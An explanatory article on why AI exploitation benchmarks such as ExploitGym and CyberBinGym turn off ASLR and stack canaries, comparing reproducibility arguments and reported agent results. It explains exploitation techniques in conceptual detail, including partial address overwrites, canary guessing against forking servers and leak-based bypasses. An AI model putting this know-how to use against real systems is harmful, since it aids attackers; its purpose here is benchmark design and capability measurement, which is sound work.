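# Reproducible grading as a reason AI exploitation benchmarks disable ASLR and stack canaries

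## What do ASLR and stack canaries do, and what does an exploitation benchmark measure?

An exploitation benchmark is a set of tasks that measures whether an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack on it. AI companies and researchers use the scores to judge how much a model could help an attacker or a defender. Many of these benchmarks run the target program with two standard defences turned off. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves parts of a program to new addresses each time it starts. A stack canary is a secret value that lets a program detect one common kind of memory corruption and stop. Most desktop Linux software runs with both. A common argument for turning them off is that it makes results reproducible. The strength of that argument depends on how the two defences work and what "reproducible"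 refers to.

### From a bug to an exploit

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. These bugs mostly affect software written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep each read and write within bounds. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft and Google attribute up to 70% of the vulnerabilities in their products to memory-safety problems.

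The textbook case is a stack overflow. Suppose a function reserves space for a 16-character name and copies in whatever the user typed, without checking the length. That space is on the stack, the region of memory where a running program keeps its functions' local variables. The program also stores a return address nearby, which is the location of the instruction to continue from when the function ends. A 40-character name fills the space and overwrites what comes next, including the return address. If the extra characters are nonsense, the program jumps to a nonsense address and crashes, but an attacker who chooses them well can control where the program continues.

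The missing length check is the bug, and the crash only proves that it exists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities, describes exploitation as turning a vulnerability into a concrete security impact, such as running code or opening files without permission. To do that in the example, the attacker has to overwrite the return address without stopping the program and know an address worth jumping to. Stack canaries make the first step harder, and ASLR the second.

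ASLR and stack canaries are protections (also called "mitigations" or "hardening" in security papers), which are defences in the compiler, operating system or program that make a memory-safety bug harder to exploit. A protected target is a benchmark program that runs with the protections its real users would normally have, while an unprotected target runs without some or all of them.

### What ASLR moves

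A program's memory layout is the set of addresses of its code, libraries, stack and heap during one run. The heap holds data in memory that the program requests while running. If the layout never changed, an attacker could find the useful addresses in their own copy of the program and write them into the exploit. With ASLR on, the stack, heap and shared libraries get new starting addresses each time the program runs, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* page. ASLR is on by default on most Linux systems.

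ASLR moves the program's own code only if its developers built it as a position-independent executable (PIE), a program file that runs correctly wherever the system loads it. Without PIE, the code sits at the same address on every run even with ASLR fully on, so "ASLR enabled" doesn't fully describe a target. According to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* page, PIE became the default on 64-bit PCs in release 16.10 and on all architectures in 17.10.

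Engineers measure ASLR's randomness in bits, where *n* bits give 2ⁿ possible positions. For libraries and PIE code on x86-64, the architecture of most PCs and servers, the Linux kernel accepts settings from 28 to 32 bits. A user who filed a bug report about Arch Linux's *6.14.7.arch2-1* kernel package described 28 as the upstream default and 32 as the hardened setting that many distributions use. According to a thread on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, Ubuntu went from 28 to 32 bits between its kernels 6.5.0-21 and 6.5.0-25, which increased the number of possible positions from about 268 million to 4.3 billion.

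The setting alone does not determine how random the addresses are. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) reports measurements from more than four million samples on each of two kernels under Ubuntu 22.04, both older than Ubuntu's switch to 32 bits. Program code, heap and small libraries had about 28.8 bits of randomness, and the main stack had about 30.8. Large libraries had 28.8 bits on kernel 5.17 but only 19 on kernel 6.4, a side effect of a change meant to speed up memory management. Nineteen bits gives about 524,000 possible positions. At the 300 guesses per second the paper assumes, an attacker can try all the positions in 20 bits in about an hour.

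The regions also move in groups. All parts of the program file keep their distances from one another, and the libraries sit side by side or with small gaps between them. An address leak, in which an exploit obtains a randomised address from the running program, can therefore reveal many other addresses. The heap follows the program's code at a random distance. In a patch to the kernel's *x86* code, Cook (2024) increased the randomness of that distance from 13 bits to 18, or from about 8,000 possible values to about 262,000. The last 12 bits of a code or library address never change, because the kernel moves memory in whole pages of 4,096 bytes.

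### What a stack canary checks

In the 16-character name example, a canary would sit between the name and the return address, so an overflow that writes straight ahead would overwrite the canary before reaching the return address. The program writes the canary when it enters the function and checks it just before leaving, and the value is typically chosen at random when the program starts, as *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) explains. If the canary has changed, the program terminates instead of using the return address.

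On x86-64 Linux with the GNU C library (glibc), the canary is a 64-bit value whose lowest byte is always zero, which leaves at most 56 random bits. The zero byte is there because many C functions that copy text stop when they reach one, so an overflow through such a function has trouble writing the correct canary back.

Depuydt and colleagues cite a survey that found stack canaries in 85% of desktop binaries, but they also describe the limits of canaries. A canary does not detect a write that skips over it, and an exploit that first reads the canary's value can write it back. Canaries also do not detect heap overflows, so for many bugs it makes no difference whether they are enabled.

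ASLR and stack canaries affect repeatability differently. Under ASLR, an exploit that relies on a guessed address may work on one run and fail on the next. An exploit that overwrites a canary with the wrong value fails on practically every run, even though the canary's value is random.

### When the random values change

Linux picks a new random memory layout and canary each time a program starts. *The Illusion of Randomness* notes that Windows and macOS randomise some parts of memory only when the machine boots.

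Many servers start one parent process that forks, or copies itself, for each incoming connection. Each copy inherits the parent's memory, including its layout and normally its canary. If an attack crashes one copy, the parent handles the next connection with another that has the same values. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) describes how this lets attackers guess the canary, since each crash or survival is evidence about its value. It also mentions remedies that give every child process a fresh canary but slow the program considerably. In a benchmark, therefore, only restarting the server is certain to draw new values, because reconnecting may reach another copy with the old ones.

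### Other protections

Four more protections come up in the benchmarks.

- Non-executable memory: the processor refuses to run instructions stored in data regions such as the stack and heap, which, as Ubuntu's *Process and memory protections* page puts it, reduces the areas an attacker can use to run code.
- RELRO ("relocation read-only"): the loader makes tables of addresses that the program uses to find library functions read-only, so that an overwrite cannot redirect them.
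- KASLR: ASLR for the Linux kernel itself, with a new load address at each boot.
- The V8 heap sandbox: V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, replaces raw addresses in its heap with bounded entries in a table, so that a corrupted object does not lead directly to arbitrary memory.

### The parts of a benchmark task

According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, most cybersecurity evaluations have four components: a sandboxed target, inputs that influence difficulty, tools and a grader. For exploitation, it is convenient to treat the tools as part of the agent's attempt, so the four components become the target, the material the agent receives, the attempt and the grader. ExploitGym illustrates each of them.

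The target is a vulnerable program, V8 build or Linux kernel in a container or virtual machine. The agent can interact with it many times and ask for a reset to a clean state. The agent's materials include the source code, build scripts, compiled files, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. Wang and colleagues withhold the official patch by default.

An agent attempt is one run of the agent on a task, from prompt to final submission. In ExploitGym's main experiments, each model had one attempt per task with a two-hour limit, and the protections under study were turned off on the target.

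The grader is the program or procedure that decides whether the exploit succeeded. ExploitGym first checks whether the agent captured the flag, a freshly generated secret in each target that the agent can obtain only by running unauthorized code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes after this review.

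The score depends on all four parts together. Yan notes that Mythos Preview went from 157 exploits to 204 when given six hours instead of two, with no change to the model or the bugs. The score reflects whether an agent can exploit the raw bug and, if protections are on, whether it can also get past the defences that live software would have. An agent that can reset the target and try again needs to capture the flag only once, so an exploit that works one time in ten can earn the same credit as one that works every time.

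### Four meanings of "reproducible"

ExploitGym comes in "reproducible containerized environments", and most benchmarks are described in similar terms. "Reproducible" can mean at least four things, and ASLR affects them very differently.

The simplest kind of reproducibility is *the same build*, meaning that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same program file, with the same compiler options and libraries. Containers do this well, and ASLR doesn't interfere, because it acts when the program loads and doesn't change the file. PIE and the canary check are set at build time, so protected and unprotected versions are different files, but a container can preserve either one.

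*The same target behaviour* is a stronger requirement. It means that two fresh starts of that file, given the same input, should do the same thing in memory. A container does not guarantee this, because it shares the host machine's kernel, which picks a new memory layout for every new process. The range of possible layouts also depends on the host. In the Launchpad thread, the debugging tool ThreadSanitizer stopped working when Ubuntu raised its setting for this range to 32 bits, and worked again once a user set it back to 28. Behaviour can also vary for reasons other than ASLR. In kernel tasks, Wang and colleagues point to noise from other processes in the shared heap and to bugs that depend on timing.

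Reproducible grading can also mean *the same verdict on the same exploit*. After the agent has finished, the grader runs the agent's exploit again on a fresh copy of the target. Each such run is a replay, and the share of replays that succeed is the exploit's reliability. If the target behaves identically every time and the grader is deterministic, the verdict will repeat. But a repeatable verdict does not require a repeatable target. An exploit that begins with an address leak can calculate the current layout and adjust to it, so it may succeed on every replay even if no two layouts match. For less reliable exploits, a benchmark can set a pass rule that turns several replays into one verdict, such as three successes out of three. The grader can also introduce variation. ExploitGym's two AI judges agreed on 294 of 313 tasks, and human reviewers settled the rest.

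Finally, reproducibility can mean *the same result from a repeated agent attempt*. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes, and one may produce an exploit while the other does not. Fixing the addresses in the target does not remove that randomness. Measuring it requires repeated attempts, and Wang and colleagues list their single attempt per task as a limitation of their results.

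A benchmark builder could give three reasons for switching ASLR and canaries off. First, success becomes repeatable, because with a fixed memory layout an exploit that worked once should work again, including on someone else's machine. Second, a program can check success, so no expert has to decide whether a failed run means a bad exploit or bad luck. Third, and this has little to do with reproducibility, a task without protections depends more on the bug itself and less on the defences around it, which should make its difficulty easier to set.

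## Which benchmarks switch protections off, and what reasons do their builders give?

Benchmarks differ in whether they keep protections on. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym's main experiments with them off. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents compiled programs without source code and added a set of standard protections only in a later test. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept every deployed protection on for V8, and *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) kept them on for Android kernels.

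Other test sets have no clear policy on these protections. *Good News for Script Kiddies* (2025) tested language models on SEED Labs, a collection of computer security teaching exercises, and never mentions ASLR or canaries. Cybench and PwnGPT, both from 2025, use tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which players attack purpose-built programs to obtain a secret string. The people who wrote those tasks probably chose the protections.

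Builders who leave protections off explain their choice much less than those who keep them on. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wijayadi and colleagues write that they turned off ASLR or canaries to make results repeatable, let a program check success, or make difficulty easier to set.

| Benchmark | Date | Target | Protections in the headline score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | 898 tasks from real bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Off: ASLR, PIE and canaries for ordinary programs; ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8; KASLR and limits on user namespaces for the kernel | Varying protections isolates their effect. No reason for scoring with them off |
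| CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues | November 2026 | 100 tasks from real bugs in compiled programs | Partly off: builds without the full hardening set; exact settings and ASLR not stated | None |
| SEED Labs study, *Good News for Script Kiddies* | May 2025 | Five teaching exercises | Not stated | None |
| Cybench and PwnGPT | 2025 | CTF tasks | Probably whatever each task's author chose | No single setting to explain |
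| ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley | May 2026 | 41 real bugs in V8 | On, including ASLR, canaries and the heap sandbox | Turning protections off changes the capability being measured |
| Aftershock, Shehada and Qian | November 2026 | Real bugs in Android kernels | On, including KASLR | To find out whether earlier results carry over to production Android |

### What "off" means in practice

ExploitGym has the most precise settings. Its 520 tasks on ordinary programs have one switch for canaries and another for both ASLR and PIE. Wang and colleagues turn ASLR on or off in the operating system and recompile the program to add or remove canaries and PIE. The 185 V8 tasks have switches for ASLR and the heap sandbox.

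The 193 kernel tasks have two switches, one for KASLR and one for whether ordinary users can create user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process extra powers inside an isolated environment. Those powers let the process reach more kernel code, which makes the kernel easier to attack. The list of switches doesn't include non-executable memory or RELRO, so a target in the "off" setting may still have had both.

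Wijayadi and colleagues don't list the settings of CyberBinGym's original builds, but their accounts of individual runs give some clues. They reran some tasks after rebuilding the programs with canaries, PIE, full RELRO, non-executable stacks and Fortify, a compiler option that adds length checks to common C library functions. In one task, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, here running GPT-5.6) exploited a stack overflow in the original build, but the canary check stopped the same overflow in the hardened build. Codex's exploit for the original build also overwrote a table of library addresses that full RELRO would have made read-only, so at least that program had neither an effective canary nor full RELRO.

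It is less clear whether the original builds had non-executable memory. In 15 of its 20 successful runs, Codex used a tool that searches a program for existing pieces of code to reuse. An attacker has less need for such a tool if the program will run injected code, so its use suggests that many of the original builds already had non-executable memory.

ASLR was probably on in CyberBinGym's main run. It isn't one of the protections added in the hardened builds, yet Wijayadi and colleagues say that random addresses made attacks on those builds a matter of chance. CyberBinGym also runs its targets in containers, which take their ASLR setting from the host machine, where it is normally on. Citing CyberBinGym as a benchmark with ASLR off would therefore be a mistake. The main run lacked some or all of the protections that a compiler adds.

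Wijayadi and colleagues describe their tasks as compiled under "realistic deployment configurations". That description is hard to reconcile with a hardened rerun that adds protections most current Linux software already has. The age of the programs may explain part of the discrepancy, since some need an environment as old as Ubuntu 16.04, which came out before Ubuntu made PIE the default.

ASLR is probably on for CTF tasks that run in containers, too. A benchmark that reuses a CTF program keeps its canary and PIE settings, which CTF authors choose as part of the puzzle. They might leave canaries out of a beginner's stack-overflow task and include them in a harder one that requires the player to leak the canary first. A total score on Cybench or PwnGPT may therefore combine results from protected and unprotected targets.

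### The SEED Labs study and automatic verification

*Good News for Script Kiddies* is the only one of these works to give automatic checking as a reason for leaving something out, but it left out whole exercises. The researchers selected five SEED labs: buffer overflow, return-to-libc (an attack that reuses library code), format strings, race conditions and Dirty COW, a Linux kernel bug that depends on timing. They excluded two others, one on environment variables and privileged programs and one on writing shellcode (the small piece of machine code that an exploit runs), because of "challenges in automated verification", which they left for future work.

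Those exclusions don't support the argument for a fixed memory layout. The researchers kept the race-condition and Dirty COW labs, which would have been the obvious ones to drop if unpredictable behaviour had been the obstacle. Even when every address is fixed, the same race-condition attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because it works only when two operations happen to overlap in the right way. The researchers may have dropped the other two labs because success was hard to define. A shellcode lab, for instance, has several small programming tasks and no single break-in for a grader to detect.

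The scoring didn't depend on repeated execution either. The researchers solved each lab by hand, compared the model's final code with their solution and counted the errors that prevented the exploit from working. They did this for two versions of each lab, both without the original guiding comments. In the second version, they also replaced variable and function names with numbered labels to make it harder for a model to recall a solution from its training data.

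The instructions for SEED's buffer-overflow lab are the best clue to the settings. They have students turn off ASLR and canaries at first to keep the attack simple, then turn them back on in later tasks. If the researchers followed those instructions, both protections were off for at least part of that lab. SEED does this for teaching reasons, which are closer to the argument about difficulty than to the one about reproducibility.

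### The reasons that builders state

Wang and colleagues say they vary the protections on each task, "isolating their impact on agent performance". They expect this to help security practitioners reassess established defences against AI attackers, and to help AI researchers study whether models can reason their way past several barriers in a row. Both are good reasons to have an "off" setting, because measuring a protection's effect requires a comparison without it. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the main results come from the "off" setting and the protected results from a follow-up.

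Wang and colleagues attribute reproducibility to the containers that package every configuration, whether protections are on or off. They also limit each agent to four processor cores and 8 GB of memory so that conditions match between runs.

Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, similarly recommends a container and a deterministic grader to make a test environment reproducible. He recommends the container because differences between operating-system versions can change how a program behaves. He doesn't ask for a fixed memory layout. In ExploitBench, he and Lee kept ASLR on and put most of their effort into preserving the build. They fixed the exact versions of the base system, its packages, the V8 source and its dependencies, so that someone who rebuilds the environment years later will get the same software.

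Two of the papers explain why they removed another kind of memory check, called sanitizers, but neither explains the missing canaries. Sanitizers are debugging checks that stop a program at its first invalid memory access. Many of the tasks in ExploitGym and CyberBinGym started as reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that compiles open-source programs with sanitizers and feeds them malformed input to find crashes. Wang and colleagues removed the sanitizers because a program that stops at the first error can't be exploited any further. Wijayadi and colleagues removed them from the programs they gave to agents because the checks and their error messages would have revealed where the bug was. The lack of an explanation for the missing canaries is weak evidence about motive, but nobody can cite these two papers for the claim that reproducibility was the reason.

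Builders who keep protections on explain their choice more directly. Lee and Brumley argue that evaluations that disable deployed protections such as the V8 sandbox "change the capability being measured". They wanted to know whether a model can do the work that Google pays for in v8CTF, which offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit for a given bug in the deployed version of V8. Testing that requires a target with the deployed protections. Their target still leaves out Chrome's separate process sandbox, because it is V8's standalone shell and not the whole browser.

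Shehada and Qian list disabling KASLR as one of several simplifications in earlier kernel evaluations. Others include giving the agent a ready-made input that triggers the bug and testing programs started from a command line, whereas a real attack on a phone would start from an app. They say it is unclear how far such results apply to production Android, and they built Aftershock to find out. In Aftershock, the exploit has to start in an ordinary app, with KASLR on and limits on which system calls the app can make. The kernel also has control-flow integrity, which checks that certain jumps in the code go only to permitted destinations.

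Aftershock also gives the agent a convenient place to work without removing the graded target's protections. While developing an exploit, the agent has administrator access to a virtual machine, where it can inspect the kernel and read its logs. The grader then runs the finished app on a separate, freshly started machine that the agent can't inspect. ExploitBench similarly lets agents use debugging builds and modify the source code, but it counts a submission only if it works on builds they can't change. A builder who worries that protections make a target too awkward to study could relax them only on the development machine.

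A smaller set of experiments, *anamnesis release*, keeps ASLR and non-executable memory on in every scenario and varies other protections. The baseline has PIE but leaves the table of library addresses writable. A builder can therefore isolate the effect of a protection without starting from a target that has no protections, as long as one configuration serves as the reference point.

### Reasons that can only be inferred

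Cost is one plausible reason that ExploitGym's headline results come from runs with protections off. Wang and colleagues ran seven models on 898 tasks, for 6,286 attempts, then repeated only the 369 successful ones with protections on. For GPT-5.5, at an average of $34.55 per task, a second full run would have cost about $31,000. Running the easier setting first limits the second run to attempts that might succeed, assuming that an agent that can't exploit a bug without protections won't exploit it with them. Wang and colleagues don't give cost as the reason for this order, although they do cite it for limiting the six-hour runs to two models. Wijayadi and colleagues used the same order, and their hardened test covered only the 20 tasks that Codex had already exploited.

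With one attempt per task, some failures were probably bad luck. The filter excluded every task an agent failed without protections from that agent's protected runs, including any it could have solved on another attempt.

Another likely motive is to keep the scores far enough apart to compare models. Even with protections off, four of the seven models solved 15 tasks or fewer, and those same four solved nothing in the protected reruns. A benchmark on which most models score zero can't rank them or show gradual improvement. The results fit this version of the difficulty argument well, but Wang and colleagues don't make it. Wijayadi and colleagues rate each task's difficulty by how hard the vulnerable code is to reach, how hard a triggering input is to build, how visible the crash is, and how complex the program and its patch are, rather than by which protections are on.

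Some builders may also disable protections out of habit. Wang and colleagues cite as a limitation of earlier research on automatic exploit generation that it often assumed "certain defenses disabled or predetermined heap layouts". Builders can also inherit settings from the materials they reuse. CyberBinGym's build instructions came from OSS-Fuzz, which is used to find crashes, a task for which canaries and PIE are of little use. The original builds may lack these protections because nobody added them.

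There is less support for the idea that builders had to disable protections to make results repeatable or check them automatically. Wang and colleagues graded the protected reruns with the same method as the main experiment, and Wijayadi and colleagues also scored their hardened programs by flag capture. Neither group reports having to change its grader. The closest Wang and colleagues come to the reproducibility argument is a comment on one V8 exploit by GPT-5.4, which no longer ran code once they restored the protections, in part because ASLR "prevents reliable pointer derivation". They offer this as evidence that the protection works, not as a reason to leave it off.

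### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The builders of an older contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, did remove randomness on purpose to make results repeatable. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the contest's final in 2016. Seven systems competed to find, exploit and patch bugs without human help. The programs under attack ran on DECREE, a reduced version of Linux that DARPA created for the contest.

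DECREE gave programs only seven system calls, compared with several hundred in ordinary Linux. These let a program send and receive data, wait for input, allocate and release memory, get random numbers, and exit, but not open files or start threads. DECREE had no ASLR, so a program loaded at the same addresses every time, and the organisers could reproduce its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. This design was meant to let referees replay an attack and get the same outcome, and to let other researchers repeat the experiments.

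DARPA did much more than turn off ASLR on an ordinary Linux machine. It also controlled the random numbers that programs requested and removed most of the ways the rest of the system could affect those programs. A current benchmark that only disables ASLR has fixed addresses, but its targets can still use threads, read the clock and get random numbers from the kernel.

If a target is completely predictable, a competitor could submit a recording of the expected result. DARPA prevented this by choosing some values at run time. A competitor could prove a vulnerability in one of two ways. The first was to take control of the program's instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and of one other processor register. The referee supplied the required values for both after the test had started. The second was to read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data in the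 program's memory and send them back. In both cases the grader could check the result without a human expert, and an answer prepared in advance would fail. Lee and Brumley's grader also uses values chosen at run time, but with ASLR on.

DARPA deliberately made DECREE's programs incompatible with ordinary systems, partly so that exploits from the contest would be harmless elsewhere. Competitors could also add their own protections when they patched a program, and the scoring took account of how well the patched version resisted attack and how much it slowed down. Fixing missing protections was therefore part of the teams' job. Agents in ExploitGym and CyberBinGym only attack, so nobody restores the protections during a run.

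Even with all this control over execution, the organisers didn't know every bug in their programs. Brumley, whose team won the contest, says that half of the contest's hand-made challenge programs had vulnerabilities their designers didn't know about, despite what he puts at $60 million spent on contest design. The run-time checks still worked because they tested what an exploit achieved, whichever bug it used. ExploitGym counts only exploits that use the intended bug, so it needs its AI review.

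## How does a fixed memory layout make success repeatable, and what stays random?

Benchmark builders rarely cite repeatability as their reason for turning ASLR off, but the argument is easy to check. If a target always loads at the same addresses, runs on a single thread, and never reads the clock or requests random numbers, its behaviour depends only on its input. An exploit then has the same result on every replay, whether it captures the flag or crashes the target, so one replay is enough to show whether it works.

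In the 16-character name example, a fixed layout lets the exploit's author write the new return address as a constant that works on every replay. With ASLR on, the same bytes usually crash the program.

### Addresses seen in a debugger

A fixed layout also helps an agent develop an exploit. The agent can run its own copy of the target in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory, and note the addresses it needs. Those addresses will be correct for the graded copy only if both copies run the same way.

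CyberBinGym helps keep the memory layout seen during debugging the same as the target's. Wijayadi and colleagues put modern analysis tools in one container, and debuggers and the target's original libraries in another. The service under attack uses the same libraries as the debugging container. A newer version could change the distances between functions even with ASLR off.

Stack addresses that stay the same across runs in one setup can still differ in another. A Linux program's stack begins with its environment variables and command-line arguments, so a longer file path or an extra variable can shift the addresses that follow. GDB, a common debugger, sets two environment variables of its own, so a stack address found in GDB can be wrong outside it.

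Debuggers can also hide ASLR, because many turn it off for the programs they launch so that addresses stay the same between sessions. In the forum thread *Running LLDB in a container*, a user reports that LLDB couldn't start a program in a default Docker container because the container blocked the system call LLDB uses to turn ASLR off. Removing Docker's system-call filter solved the problem. But with the filter removed, an agent would see constant addresses in the debugger while the service it has to attack gets new ones at every start.

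### Leaks, guesses and hardcoded addresses

With ASLR on, an exploit's reliability depends mostly on how it gets its addresses.

An exploit with a reliable address leak can adjust to each new memory layout, so it should succeed on nearly every run unless something other than the layout interferes.

If an exploit has to guess *k* random bits, each of the 2ᵏ possibilities is equally likely, so one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. An exploit may need to guess only a few bits, because the last 12 bits of a code or library address never change. Programs write memory in whole bytes of 8 bits, so an exploit that replaces only the last two bytes of an existing address changes 16 bits, 12 of which are already known, and has 4 left to guess. Wang and colleagues report that agents in ExploitGym got past ASLR in roughly this way, by partially overwriting addresses and repeatedly guessing a few low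 bits.

An exploit that hardcodes an address from an earlier run works only if every random bit of that address comes out the same again. With 28 random bits, the chance is about one in 268 million.

The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ. The middle row of this table shows the results for *k* = 4.

| How the exploit gets its addresses | One try | At least one success in 3 | At least one success in 50 |
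|---|---|---|---|
| Sound leak | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Guesses 4 bits | 6.25% (1 in 16) | About 18% | About 96% |
| Hardcodes an address with 28 random bits | 1 in 268 million | 1 in 89 million | 1 in 5.4 million |

ASLR reduces repeatability most in the middle row. An agent that can reset the target fifty times will almost certainly capture the flag with an exploit that works 1 time in 16, but the same exploit will almost certainly fail when a grader replays it once. Turning ASLR off removes this disagreement because there are no randomized addresses to guess.

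For the other two rows, one replay will nearly always give the right verdict, because an exploit with a sound leak keeps working and one with a hardcoded address keeps failing. ASLR makes a verdict hard to repeat mainly for exploits that guess a small number of bits, so the case for a fixed layout depends on how many of an agent's exploits do this. Wang and colleagues describe the technique but don't count how often agents used it.

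The formula assumes that the layout is randomised again before each try. A forking server's copies all share one layout, so sixteen different guesses are certain to include the right one. If the layout changed each time, sixteen tries would have only about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the argument fails for canaries

Turning ASLR off doesn't make the canary constant, because Linux gives each new process random bytes regardless of the ASLR setting, and glibc builds the canary from them. A target with ASLR off and canaries on would therefore not be repeatable if repeatability required every random value to be fixed.

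In practice, the random canary does little to reduce repeatability. An exploit that overwrites it blindly has a one in 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) chance of writing the correct value, so it will almost certainly fail every time the grader runs it.

Exploits that read the canary first, or avoid it altogether, don't become less repeatable because of it either.

The main exception is again a forking server, where an attacker can guess the canary one byte at a time. This takes at most 1,792 guesses (256 for each of the seven random bytes), but the number varies with the canary's value, so whether the exploit finishes can depend on the time limit. A builder can allow enough time for the guesses without removing canaries from every other target.

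Repeatability is a much better reason to turn off ASLR than to turn off canaries. It isn't a good reason to remove PIE, because a PIE program also loads at a predictable address when ASLR is off. ExploitGym has a separate switch for canaries, so Wang and colleagues could have fixed the layout in their main experiments and left the canaries in. Removing canaries mostly makes more stack overflows exploitable, which changes the benchmark's difficulty.

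### Measured success rates in HAVE

In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) ran prepared exploits against the same programs at several levels of protection and counted the successes. Their system estimates how likely an attacker is to break into a particular machine, so models of company and industrial networks don't have to rely on generic severity scores. They did not test AI agents.

HAVE runs each target in a virtual machine. Before every trial, it restores a saved snapshot, which takes about 98 milliseconds. It then runs the exploit and records success or failure. Sammartino and Pasquini ran 30 to 100 trials for each combination of bug and protection level.

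They wrote four small C programs, each with a different type of bug. The stack overflow resembles the 16-character name example. In the format-string bug, the program treats a user's text as formatting instructions, which can expose or change its memory. In the use-after-free bug, the program keeps using heap memory it has already released. The command-injection bug passes a user's text to the system shell, so an attacker can run commands without corrupting memory.

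The low level has no protections. The medium level has ASLR, canaries, non-executable memory and partial RELRO, but no PIE. The high level adds PIE and full RELRO.

| Bug | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Format string | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Use-after-free | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Command injection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every exploit worked every time at the low level, as expected with a fixed layout. But five of the eight success rates with protections on were also 0 or 1. For instance, the use-after-free exploit succeeded in all 50 trials at the medium level, because canaries don't protect the heap and, without PIE, the program's own code didn't move.

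Sammartino and Pasquini attribute the stack overflow's 0.20 success rate to partial guessing of the canary, helped by the fixed address of the program's code. With PIE and full RELRO added, the exploit failed in all 100 trials, though its true success rate could still be a few percent.

The format-string exploit still worked a third of the time at the high level because the bug itself leaked an address. With a reliable leak, the rate should have been close to 1. Sammartino and Pasquini attribute the 0.33 to their leak strategy and treat all their rates as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so a better exploit for the same bug might succeed much more often.

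A public exploit for a real heap overflow in sudo, the Linux program that runs commands with administrator rights, succeeded in all 50 trials against a build without PIE on a system with ASLR off. It failed in all 100 trials against Ubuntu 20.04's normal build, with PIE and ASLR on. The exploit depended on fixed distances in the heap, so it behaved much like one with a hardcoded address.

HAVE's intermediate rates are hard to interpret because the snapshot is taken after the target program has loaded, when Linux has already chosen its layout and canary. Sammartino and Pasquini write that restoring the snapshot resets the memory layout to "an identical baseline", but also say they needed 100 trials for some bugs because ASLR made the results vary. If the layout was identical each time, the variation must have had another source, such as random guesses by the exploit or differences in timing.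 The 0.20 would then describe one layout, not the average over many. A benchmark that borrows this design should start a new copy of the target after each restore.

The zeros at the high level also need caution. Before using an exploit with variable results, HAVE checks that its success rate on a reference machine falls within the range expected for that protection level. One example in the paper is an expected rate of 0.00 for a fully protected program, so an exploit that did unexpectedly well there would have failed the check. The levels also change several protections at once, so the results can't show how much of the stack overflow's drop came from canaries and how much from ASLR.

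### Randomness outside the memory layout

Real programs rarely meet the conditions of the simple argument, because they use threads, share a machine with other processes and wait for network connections.

In Aftershock, Shehada and Qian ran each of 17 agent-written Android kernel exploits ten times, on a freshly started virtual machine with KASLR on. Seven exploits worked all ten times, five worked nine times, three worked eight times, one worked three times and one worked once.

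Shehada and Qian trace the two weak results mainly to timing and kernel activity. Turning KASLR off would not remove either cause. Both exploits had to win a race between two operations. In the exploit that worked three times, background network tasks disturbed the timing. The exploit that worked once had a window of less than a microsecond, and the kernel sometimes disrupted its heap preparation by moving memory to make larger free blocks.

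The more reliable exploits either didn't depend on chance or could retry safely. Some checked the memory layout before writing anything, so they could try again instead of crashing if the layout was bad. When an exploit worked in fewer than eight of its ten runs, Shehada and Qian asked the agent to improve it. One exploit went from four successes in ten to ten in ten for $7.76 in model costs, while another stayed at three in ten after $305.43. The agent can therefore sometimes make success more repeatable by fixing the exploit, without any change to the target.

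The heap layout can differ even between two runs on the same kernel. For one bug in Aftershock, the agent's program gained administrator rights when launched from a developer's command line. Repackaging it as an ordinary app changed the heap layout and the set of open files, and the exploit stopped working. The order in which threads request memory can have a similar effect in a multithreaded user program.

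Reliability also depends on the machine. One exploit worked ten times out of ten on Aftershock's virtual machine, and the agent adapted it to a Pixel 10 phone. But the agent couldn't adapt it to a Pixel 9, on either of two Android versions, because of differences in timing and kernel scheduling.

Machine load also affects whether an exploit succeeds. *Take a Step Further* (2024) tested a way of arranging kernel memory on 15 bugs and succeeded with 14 of them. Success rates were often close to 100% under moderate load, but the paper predicts lower rates on an extremely busy system. A benchmark that runs many targets in parallel on one server could create such load. An exploit might then score worse in a large evaluation than in a replay on an idle machine, even with every address the same in both.

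Some of the randomness comes from the benchmark's own software. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. Many attacks on web applications, such as slipping commands into a database query, don't depend on memory addresses, so ASLR is mostly irrelevant to them. The benchmark still had trouble with reproducibility. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe several fixes:

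- The application and the program that evaluates the attack started at the same time, and the result could depend on which was ready first. The new version prevents this.
- More conservative timeouts and retry counts make it less likely that a slow response changes a result.
- One task had problems on modern Linux kernels, which a container image can't prevent because it doesn't include a kernel.
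- Package versions are now locked, so that rebuilding the environment gives the same software.

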